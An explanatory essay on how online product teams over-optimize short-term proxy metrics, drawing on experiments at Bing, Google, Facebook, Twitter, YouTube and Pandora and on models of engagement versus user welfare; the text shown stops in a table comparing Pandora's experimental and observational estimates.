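# Why product teams over-optimize short-term metrics, with lessons for AI assistants

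## What product teams measure, and what counts as over-optimizing

Companies that run online services, such as search engines, social networks and shops, judge most product changes by metrics, which are numbers computed from what users do (clicks, searches, purchases, return visits) or from the ratings they give. The results a company wants most, usually revenue and a loyal user base over years, take too long to appear to guide weekly decisions, so product teams use numbers they can get sooner and assume that both will improve together. When that assumption is wrong, a team can hit its targets for months while making the business worth less. Developers of AI assistants face a similar problem because they tune and launch their products partly on the basis of users' approval.

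*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a much-cited A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. An A/B test randomly gives some users a changed product and compares them with users who keep the old one. In this test, a bug in the changed version produced very poor search results, but distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. These increases mattered because Bing's top executives had set share of all searches and revenue per search as long-term goals, and many projects had incentives to raise them.

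People who got bad results searched again, which increased the number of queries, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked better next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these two metrics were a sound guide, Bing should deliberately make its results worse. They compare this to a shop that raises its prices, where revenue rises at first but customers then leave for competitors.

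They then took the query goal apart. Bing's distinct queries in a month equal

users × (sessions per user) × (distinct queries per session),

where a session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users is no help in an A/B test, because the experimenters themselves fix the size of each group. Queries per session is ambiguous: a rise can mean that people are struggling, and a fall can mean that they have given up. That leaves sessions per user, which Bing made a key part of its test for launching changes, on the reasoning that satisfied people come back more.

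Kohavi and colleagues inferred the bug's long-run damage rather than measuring it. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, came closer to measuring this kind of damage. They ran a 47-day experiment between January and March 2011 with 2.2 million users of a search engine that Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, identify as Bing. About half the users got an older, cruder ranking algorithm. It changed or reordered the top ten results for nearly every query, though many popular queries kept the same top three or five.

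On the first day, users with the worse ranking typed over 2% more distinct queries per session than the control group. Their sessions per user also rose for three days and then began to fall, but the fall became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. Over the whole experiment, these users were active on 4.500 days on average, compared with 4.515 for the control group. It took a very large experiment to detect this gap of about a third of one percent.

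The average hides what happened to people who actually saw bad results. Song and colleagues picked out roughly 450 queries whose top three results had become much worse, and followed about 5,000 people in each group who first typed one of them after the third week. In the degraded group, sessions per user fell 5% within a few days and 20% at the worst point. Queries per user rose for about a week, then fell below the control group's. These people also came to rely on the engine mainly for easy tasks, such as finding the home page of a site they already knew. Such queries rose from around 40% of their searches to as much as 64%.

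There was no sign of more people leaving altogether, and Song and colleagues report nothing about revenue. We can therefore only infer that Microsoft earns less when users return less often, though the inference is fairly safe because people can easily switch to another search engine.

### How a test becomes a decision

In an A/B test, the company's software randomly assigns each user to the old or new version and keeps them there on later visits. Since the two groups differ only by chance at the start, any difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the change. This difference is called the treatment effect. The team also needs a launch criterion, the metric or rule the company uses to decide whether to release the change (known in the experimentation literature as an "overall evaluation criterion"). For example, when Microsoft's property site tested six designs of a "Find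 a home" box, the criterion was average revenue per user, and the winning design raised it by almost 10%.

Companies rely on these tests because intuition is a poor guide to which ideas will work. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metrics they were meant to improve, according to Kohavi and colleagues. Sigerson and colleagues, who gathered 26 experts from online platforms and universities for a day, estimate that any platform with over 10 million monthly users now runs from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. They report that typical tests last from three days to three months, and cite a survey of 13 organizations in which most ran for two weeks or less.

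Two weeks is too short to observe what the company cares about. The standard problem, as Sigerson and colleagues frame it, is to predict how a change in a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later, given seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits. Teams use quick measures like these, called proxy metrics, in place of the slow outcome. Long-term outcomes are also noisy and barely respond in the short term, as *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) points out, so even a good change may have no visible effect on them.

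A proxy metric should respond quickly and predict the long run accurately. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) presents evidence that the more sensitive a proxy was in the short term, the less it detected movements in the long-term metric. This is a problem because a team under time pressure will naturally prefer the metric that gives a clear answer by the end of the week.

Clicks are an obvious example of a short-term metric. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) reviews field tests of the software that suggests articles, videos and products to users. News sites very commonly count clicks on the suggestions, but a click doesn't show whether the reader liked the article. In one test at Google News, a new method raised clicks on recommended stories by around 30% among fairly active users. Those clicks came from other parts of the page, so total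 clicks on the site didn't rise. Some firms have moved to stricter counts. YouTube, for example, has counted a click only if the viewer went on to watch a certain fraction of the video.

### Four levels of objective

"The company maximizes clicks" can mean several things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) separates four levels at which a platform can treat a metric as its objective. One of them involves a holdout, a group of users the company keeps on the old version for months or years.

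| Level | What the metric does there | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Sets the target for the whole firm or a team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking content |
| Team goal against a holdout | Scores a team's work over 6–12 months | Difference in daily users, items viewed or quality |
| Launch criterion | Decides on one change after 1–2 weeks | Difference in clicks, items viewed or quality |
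| Weight in a ranking formula | Decides which item a user sees first | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

An imaginary news app scores each article by adding its predicted chance of a click to 0.25 times its predicted quality rating. A gossip item with a click chance of 0.20 and a quality of 0.2 scores 0.25. A careful explainer with a click chance of 0.10 and a quality of 0.8 scores 0.30, so it ranks first. An engineer proposes cutting the weight on quality to 0.1. The gossip item would then score 0.22 and the explainer 0.18, so the gossip item would rank first.

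The team tests the new weight for two weeks. Clicks rise by 3%, and because the launch criterion is an increase in clicks, the team launches the change. Six months later, the team compares its holdout with everyone else. If readers have tired of gossip, the holdout will have more daily users. But this comparison covers everything the team launched in those six months, so the gains from several good changes can mask the harm from a bad one. The chief executive watches daily users for the whole company, but that number also moves with marketing, elections and competitors' mistakes, so nobody could trace a dip in it to one weight in one formula.

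An executive can sincerely say that the company wants loyal readers while its formula optimizes for clicks. The closer a metric is to what the owners want, the slower it is and the harder it is to connect to any particular decision.

### The metric, the firm and the user

The short-run metric is a number that moves within days. The firm's long-run value is what it will earn from its users over the years. Kohavi and colleagues recommend customer lifetime value as the guiding principle for choosing a launch criterion. The user's welfare is whether people are better off for using the product. Even high revenue and frequent return visits can't establish that, because someone may open an app every day and wish they didn't.

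Over-optimization here means pushing a proxy metric past the point where further gains lower the firm's long-run value. The Bing bug would have qualified if Microsoft had launched it, because the metrics rose while users got a worse product, and Microsoft would probably have lost value in the long run. But harming users does not always hurt the firm. The comparison with a shop works only because the shop has competitors. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, likewise expect a price rise to lift revenue in the short term and probably cut it in the long term, "as users abandon". If users have no alternative, or have a habit they can't break, the firm can keep the extra revenue permanently.

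That is a different problem with different remedies. Better measurement and better staff incentives may be enough for a firm that is damaging its own future, because it already has a reason to stop. A firm that profits from harming its users has no such reason, and better measurement might just help it harm them more efficiently. The pressure to stop has to come from competitors, regulators or courts, or from people inside the firm who are willing to give up revenue.

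People inside firms often don't distinguish harm to users from harm to the company's future. Google's *2019 Commercial OKR* (2019), a slide deck on growth goals that became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case, warns that it is "Easy to drive short-term query growth that's user/LT negative", where LT evidently stands for long-term.

During a slowdown in searches in February 2019, Google declared a seven-week internal emergency over fears of missing its search revenue goals, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023). Ben Gomes, then head of search, drafted an email listing easy ways to increase the number of queries by making search worse for users, such as turning off spelling correction. He testified that Google would never have done these things and that he never sent the email to its intended recipient, the head of advertising.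 He objected to counting queries because a better search engine helps people find answers quickly, which was much the same objection as Bing's. The two men agreed to replace the query count with a metric that counts groups of queries. The episode is evidence that senior people saw the temptation to raise the count at the expense of users, but it doesn't show that they gave in to it.

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. People who like a search engine use it a lot, so the number of queries is normally a fair sign of satisfaction, but not if a team raises it by making people search twice. A participant in the workshop of Sigerson and colleagues gave another example.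 Suppose that engagement on day 7 has tracked engagement on day 60 in past experiments, and a team then decides to send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement rises, but it is no longer a good predictor of day-60 engagement. Goodhart's law describes a tendency and doesn't specify the point at which a measure fails. Chasing clicks may well improve a poor product for quite a while, and the workshop's participants thought it rare for a short-run gain to turn into a long-run loss.

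### A loss that a two-week test would miss

Suppose that a subscription service earns 1 unit of revenue a month from each user, and that 5% of users leave each month (this rate is the churn). A new user pays 1 in the first month, has a 95% chance of still being there to pay in the second, and so on. Leaving aside interest, the expected total is

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/0.05 = 20.

Now a change raises monthly revenue per user by 2% and churn from 5% to 5.2%. Lifetime value falls from 20 to 1.02/0.052, or about 19.6, so each user is worth about 2% less. An increase in churn of just 0.1 percentage points, to 5.1%, would have been enough to cancel the gain.

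The loss takes a long time to appear in the accounts. Among users who join on the same day, the change brings in more money each month than the old version would have until the eleventh month, when too few of them are left. Their total revenue doesn't fall behind what the old version would have earned until month 26.

Suppose the team tests the change for two weeks with 100,000 users in each group. Nearly all users given the new version stay and pay 2% more. If spending varies between users by about as much as its average, that gain is more than four times the typical chance difference between two such groups, so the team sees it clearly. In the same two weeks, about 2,530 users leave the old version and about 2,630 leave the new one. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 70, so the extra 100 departures look like noise. They also reduce revenue in the test by less than 0.1%, so they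 barely change the measured revenue gain.

A much larger test could detect the difference if the team measured churn and users reacted at once, but neither is certain. Subscribers whose renewal date falls after the test haven't yet had to decide whether to stay, and in the Bing experiment people at first came back more often. Jannach and Jugovac note that even at a company as large as Netflix, so few subscribers leave that it is hard to attribute differences in churn to a change in the recommendation algorithm.

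## Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

A social network has more posts than anyone has time to read, so its software chooses which to show first. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, the estimated chance that a user will click, comment on, share or watch a post. The ranking formula applies this short-run metric every time someone opens the app, whereas a launch criterion applies only when a team has a change to release.

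### From predictions to an order

The software first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts it guesses the user would like. For each candidate, a model trained on past behavior estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of action, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The software then multiplies each probability by a weight, which reflects how much the platform values that action, and adds up the results:

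score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The post with the highest score goes to the top of the feed. Suppose an app has three posts to rank and gives a click a weight of 1, a comment 5 and a share 10. The last two columns show what happens when the app adds a quality term, which subtracts 0.5 times the estimated probability that a post is clickbait.

| Post | Click | Comment | Share | Engagement score | Clickbait probability | Score with penalty |
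|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You won't believe what the mayor said" | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| A reporter's account of the city budget | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.0 | 0.38 |

On engagement alone, the mayor headline ranks first by a wide margin. With the penalty it drops to last place, and any penalty weight above about 0.31 would put the budget story ahead of it. But the top post then has a 15% chance of a click instead of 30%, so the worse feed would probably win a short test judged on clicks, as it did for the imaginary news app.

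Real formulas often have hundreds of further terms and adjustments, and nobody has a reliable way to set the weights. Cunningham and colleagues, who gathered staff from seven large platforms for a day, found no consensus on how to identify the weights that most improve retention (whether users keep coming back). Testing this would take many large, long experiments. Ordinary behavioral data is easier to use, but people who comment a lot differ from other users in many ways, so commenting may not be why they keep coming back. The participants did broadly agree that actions that take effort or show intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking an item, tend to matter more for retention than passive ones.

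### What engagement ranking gets right

The obvious alternative is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. When platforms have switched some users back to one, those users have consistently spent less time there. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The two Facebook experiments differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest a ten-day test would have understated how much engagement ranking was worth to the company.

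Twitter ran the longest of these comparisons. When it introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old chronological feed. That group still had nearly 2 million daily active accounts when Huszár, Belli and colleagues studied it in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). Cunningham and colleagues, citing Bandy and Lazovich, report that users in the group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the ranked feed.

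Even that gap may be an underestimate. People with chronological feeds still saw what people with ranked feeds chose to share, and Huszár and colleagues expect this to have narrowed the differences between the groups. But we can't attribute the whole gap to predicted engagement, because the companies compared chronological feeds with their full ranking systems, which also included quality terms.

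*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid US users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised an index of self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). Switching the algorithm off lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being.

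One can reasonably argue that this extra use reflects something good. Jonathan Stray, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argued in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it. I would find this more convincing if well-being had risen too, but short experiments rarely change such a broad measure in either direction.

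Chronological feeds aren't necessarily better at keeping out bad content, either. In the 2020 experiments, switching to a chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that Meta, which owns both, normally ranks sources lower if they repeatedly share misinformation, and a chronological feed removes that protection. On Twitter, Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, found that people with ranked feeds saw insults and similar content at a slightly lower rate, but saw more of it in total because they saw so many more tweets.

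Ranking by predicted engagement seems to serve the firm's long-run interest much better than not ranking at all. It is harder to decide how much weight to give predicted engagement and what else to include in the formula.

### Three gains that reversed

Many of the platform staff who met Cunningham and colleagues had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to be lower quality, particularly on politics and health. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike those posts.

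The relationship between engagement and quality is easy to misjudge from the posts people see. A post can reach the top of a feed because of high predicted engagement or a high quality score, so visible posts with low predicted engagement will tend to be good, even if engagement and quality are unrelated in the full pool. The staff still thought they often had enough evidence to conclude that the two really did conflict.

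In three cases, a platform compared the early and later effects of changing how much weight it gave quality or which kind of engagement it rewarded.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube stops maximizing clicks alone and adds watch time (2012) | Clicks fell | Retention rose | The company's own account, from 2021 |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered by three months and rose above the holdout's | A YouTube executive, quoted in a business book |
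| Facebook removes some quality terms for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years | A leaked internal document for the first month, a journalist's book for the second year |

In 2012, YouTube began ranking videos by watch time instead of views. Watch time is a better proxy for viewer satisfaction, since people soon stop watching a video that disappoints them. The public account of the change gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and it comes from the company, which was describing one of its own good decisions.

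The other two cases are more useful because they have numbers and dates. A team that judged the tabloid change after three weeks, on watch time alone, would have rejected it. In the Facebook experiment, the company instead removed existing protections, the most important of which were against clickbait and "adsfarm" pages. After a month, removing them looked like a small improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues report all three cases secondhand. Sigerson and colleagues also list the tabloid and Facebook cases, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm them. Neither paper gives a margin of error or the size of Facebook's loss after two years. But participants in a workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues identified changes to content quality as one of the few areas where reversals are more common, which makes the cases more plausible.

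In each case, the effect on product use reversed. These are fairly good examples of harm to the firm, since both companies sell advertising and less use eventually means fewer ads seen. They are weaker evidence about users, because nobody seems to have asked the people in these experiments whether they were better off.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It wanted to show people more posts they would discuss with friends and family and fewer they would watch or read passively, so the formula gave considerable weight to predicted comments and shares. This fits the view that active engagement is worth more than passive engagement, but people also comment to insult each other and share things that make them angry. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter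 in which posts about political opponents got about twice as many shares as posts about the poster's own side.

Facebook kept some users on the old ranking to measure the effect of the new one. According to the internal documents, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people, which compared users with a six-month holdout group, found no difference in general well-being. The company also asked users whether their feed showed people who were important to them. Although the project was meant to bring people closer together, the new ranking changed their answers very little, if at all.

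Staff also found in a 2020 analysis that users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it had very high reach, especially if it was in the top 1 or 2%. Other leaked analyses found that civic and health posts with high engagement were of low quality. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, told Hendrix that many publishers complained that the company's incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of. These findings don't isolate the effect of the 2018 change, because Facebook already ranked posts by engagement before it.

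Facebook responded in 2021 by ending the boost it gave civic posts for their predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they also treat civic and health content differently. Iyer said in 2024 that engagement remained the dominant part of the formula for everything else.

If publishers write angrier posts because the formula rewards them, as their complaints suggest, users in the holdout see those posts too. Both groups then get a worse feed, and comparing them would not reveal the harm. The surveys therefore neither demonstrate harm to users nor rule it out. These documents also don't show that Facebook lost users or revenue because of the change, so it is a much weaker example of over-optimization than the clickbait experiment, at least as a case of a company damaging its own business.

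### When more use is worth less

Session length is a good measure of value only if people leave once they stop benefiting. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people who stay longer than that. It compares them to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest actually hopes someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would have been right to refill it.

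In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
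- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants to continue.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes straight on to the next one. The paper calls this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the user looks at 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which wastes time worth *W*. Putting the phases together gives

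average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The reflective self can foresee all this. If the expected value of a visit is negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

Take *v* = 1.6, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and let the platform make its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Value of a session to the user |
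|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 (a visit would be worth −1) |

The platform sees only the middle column. Engagement rises with every change until the user abruptly goes "cold turkey", and it peaks at the point where the product has become worthless to the user. The platform could also have reached an average of eight items per session by holding the reflective self's interest for longer. With *p* = 0 and *q* = 0.875, each session would be worth 4.8 to the user, but the platform couldn't distinguish this case from the worthless one by session length alone.

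Moreishness isn't always bad. If the features that keep people consuming also make each item more valuable, engagement and value can rise together for a while before they diverge.

For most of the table, only the user is harmed. The user spends more time on the platform while benefiting less, and the platform loses only at the last step, when the user quits. Competition can make that happen sooner. If a rival product or a better hobby raises *W* to 1.2, the same user quits by the time *p* reaches 0.67.

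Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants to make its users happy but fails because it treats what people do as evidence of what they want. Better intentions wouldn't be enough to fix this. However, the model isn't backed by data, and real users would quit at different times, so a company would probably lose some users slowly while the rest used the platform more.

Users could try to train the algorithm by refusing tempting items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to find how far ahead they must plan for this to be worthwhile. Users who plan less far ahead give in, and the algorithm steers them instead. They may need to plan far ahead, but a small, deliberate signal of disinterest, such as an extra click, can reduce how far considerably.

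### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues looked at whether people's use of a real feed differed from their preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users, whose browsers recorded the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown them. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

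Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Its political tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75), and its selection as a whole left people feeling worse about their political opponents.

Twitter had found in internal tests that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. So for political content, the algorithm seems to have increased use while giving people less of what they said they wanted. But the tests covered the whole feed, so they don't establish that the political tweets caused the increase.

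What people say they want is not a perfect guide to their welfare either. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by participants' answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But this was mostly because it showed fewer tweets from political opponents, and hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same. (Several platforms already use survey answers like these as ranking signals.)

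The audit covered one point in time, and its participants, recruited online, were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It found modest harm to users in one part of the feed, but it didn't track whether they used Twitter less afterwards, so it offers no evidence of harm to the firm.

An experiment on toxic posts suggests that the firm may even benefit from showing them. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads, and some of their activity moved to social media that the extension didn't cover. A platform that hid toxic posts when its rivals didn't could therefore lose business to them, at least at first. Six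 weeks is too short to tell whether the loss would last, since the results of Facebook's clickbait experiment also favored the worse feed after one month.

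## Ads and notifications whose costs appear after the test

People judge today's ads and alerts partly by the ones they have seen before. If the ads on a search page have usually been useless, they stop looking at them. If an app keeps sending useless notifications, they mute it or open it less. A test that ends before people change their habits will measure the extra clicks but miss most of the later decline in attention and use.

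Users learn faster when a change is more obvious. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a test in which Microsoft changed a button on the MSN home page to open the Mail app instead of Outlook.com. Some people kept clicking it, expecting Outlook.com. The gap in clicks between the two versions shrank rapidly from day to day as they realized what had happened, and Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying more users.

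A very unpleasant ad can also have a lasting effect. According to *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads*, people who saw intrusive ads on Yahoo's front page visited, searched and clicked up to 6% less, and the reduction continued over sixty days. But most changes to ads are subtler, such as one more ad an hour or slightly worse ads. Few people would notice these changes, and users can take months to adjust to them.

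### Ad blindness at Google

Google's search ads group wanted to know whether showing people more ads, or worse ones, changes how willing they are to click on ads later. They called a fall in willingness "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running an A/B test for longer doesn't answer the question. If the extra ads bring in 5% more revenue in March but only 3% more in June, users may have learned to ignore them, or the immediate effect may have changed with the season or a system update. Even small changes in the immediate effect can hide what users have learned, and the group found it basically impossible to correct for them with statistical models.

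Google solved the problem by showing both groups the same ads again at the end of a long test. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from what people learned during the test. But the team has to wait months for any result.

To get results sooner, Google added another group. Google recognizes returning visitors by cookies, small files stored in their browsers. In the main treatment group, the same cookies get the extra ads every day. For the added group, Google picks a new random set of cookies each morning, shows them the extra ads for that day only, and then returns them to the normal version. On any given day, the two groups see the same kind of page in the same season, but only the main group has weeks or months of experience with the extra ads. If the main group's click rate on ads is 4% lower than the added group's, the learned effect so far is 4%. The team can repeat this comparison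 every day to track the learning over time.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved quickly at first and then leveled off, roughly along an exponential curve:

learned change after *t* days = *L* × (1 − e^(−*kt*)).

Here *L* is the change in clicks per ad once learning is complete, and *k* is the speed of learning. A single value of *k* fitted all ten changes reasonably well, so the changes differed mainly in how much people learned rather than how fast. Learning can still take a long time, though. Sigerson and colleagues note that in Google's mobile experiments, the learned effects were still growing after many weeks.

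To see what this does to revenue, it helps to write revenue from search ads as a product:

users × searches per user × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click.

Adding ads raises the third factor immediately. It may also lower the fourth immediately, if the extra ads are less relevant. Learning then lowers the fourth factor further. If *S* is the immediate percentage effect on revenue, and people go on searching as much as before, then

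long-run revenue = old revenue × (1 + *S*) × (1 + *L*).

For small changes, the long-run effect is therefore about *S* + *L*.

Suppose a search site starts showing 10% more ads. Clicks per ad fall by 4% at once, so revenue rises by 5.6% (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056). Over the following months, users learn to click on 8% fewer of the ads they see, and half of this drop happens in the first 40 days.

| Days since the change | Learned change in clicks per ad | Revenue compared with the old version |
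|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +5.6% |
| 14 | −1.7% | +3.8% |
| 40 | −4.0% | +1.4% |
| 80 | −6.0% | −0.7% |
| 160 | −7.5% | −2.3% |
| Eventually | −8.0% | −2.8% |

A two-week test would show an average gain of about 4.7%. Revenue would fall below its old level after nine weeks, and by the sixth month the site would have lost money overall. But if users had learned to click only 4% less, the site would have kept a gain of 1.4% forever. The decision depends on *L*, and the two-week result provides very little information about it.

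At Google, *L* depended mainly on quality. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the group's research paper, attributes blindness and sightedness to the relevance of previous ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. The group built a model that predicts the learned effect from quality measures available during a short test, and used it to create a launch criterion that accounts for long-term effects. The model rested on very few data points because each one required a study of about three months, and several of those studies tested similar changes. It also left out changes to the page's appearance, whose effects proved much harder to predict.

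The learned effect could be a measurement error. Dmitriev and colleagues warn that long experiments suffer from unstable cookies and survivorship bias. Someone who deletes a cookie looks like a new visitor, and if the people who dislike a change leave, those who remain will look content. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that a flaw in their cookie tracking would be unlikely to correlate so well with the quality of the ads. They also found larger effects from larger changes, as expected if users were really learning.

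Google acted on these results in 2011 by changing its ad auction to give more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It then cut the ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues describe as good for both users and the business. If halving the ads helped the business, Google had been showing more than was good for its own revenue. That makes mobile search one of the clearest cases of over-optimization by a large firm, though the evidence is Google's own account and doesn't include a revenue figure.

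In another search engine experiment, by Sahni and Zhang, making ads more prominent increased people's use of the search engine, so fewer ads are not always better. The ads may have given people useful information. Someone with a burst pipe, for example, may want to see an ad for a plumber.

### Twenty-one months of ads on Pandora

An ad that interrupts music is more plainly a drawback for the listener. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service that is free with ads. From June 2014 to April 2016, the company kept almost 35 million listeners on fixed ad schedules. Nine groups, each with 1% of all listeners, got three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Another 10% stayed on the normal schedule of four breaks an hour and an average of 1.5 ads per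 break.

Pandora scheduled between 3 and 12 ads an hour, depending on the group. The number listeners heard varied less, with group averages ranging from 2.7 to 5.0, partly because Pandora couldn't always find a suitable ad and partly because it changed the schedules only in its phone apps. Listeners responded mainly to the total number of ads, though they slightly preferred shorter, more frequent breaks.

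By the final month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening time by 2.1% and the number of listening days by 1.9%. More than four-fifths of the lost time came from people using Pandora on fewer days or not at all, and the rest came from people listening for less time on the days they used it. Goli and colleagues suggest that things like the length of a commute often determine how long people listen once they have started.

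These effects took 12 to 15 months to level off. At first, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02%, but by the end it reduced listening by 0.07%. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months, and Goli and colleagues calculate that an experiment of a month or two could have underestimated the final effect by a factor of three.

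More ads also led some people to pay $4.99 a month for the ad-free version. By the end of the experiment, one more ad per hour had produced about 15 more subscribers for every 10,000 listeners, but it had also caused about 34 more people to stop listening. Listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, while younger listeners were more likely to leave.

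Subscriptions and listening also adjust at different speeds. In a later experiment with over seven million Pandora users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that the effect on subscriptions took less than six months to settle, while the effect on listening took over a year. A six-month test would therefore measure the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

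These results don't prove that Pandora was playing too many ads for its own good. The group with the heaviest schedule heard 38% more ads per hour than the control group and listened about 3% less in the final month, so it still heard about a third more ads in total. Unless the extra ads sold for much less, Pandora probably earned more from this group than from the control group, even after 21 months. The researchers' agreement with Pandora didn't allow them to publish a full comparison of costs and benefits. A short test would have given a badly wrong estimate of how much the extra ads reduced listening, but perhaps the right answer about whether they would be profitable.

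Listeners got more interruptions, and some gave up a service they had liked. Better measurement won't necessarily help them. According to Goli and colleagues, the later experiment showed that Pandora could earn more from subscriptions, without losing ad profits, by varying the number of ads by user. They say this might leave listeners worse off.

### Could Pandora have used its existing data?

A company wouldn't need a 21-month experiment if it could get the same answer from its records. Some listeners already hear more ads than others because advertisers target particular ages and places. Goli and colleagues applied several standard statistical methods to data on the 18 million people in the control group and compared the results with those of the experiment.

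| Method | Effect of one more ad per hour on listening time | Effect on days listened |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Comparing people who heard more ads with people who heard fewer | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| The same, adjusted for past listening, age and zip code | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand across ages and regions | −11.5% | −8.9% |
| Following the same people over time | −6.6% | −2.4% |

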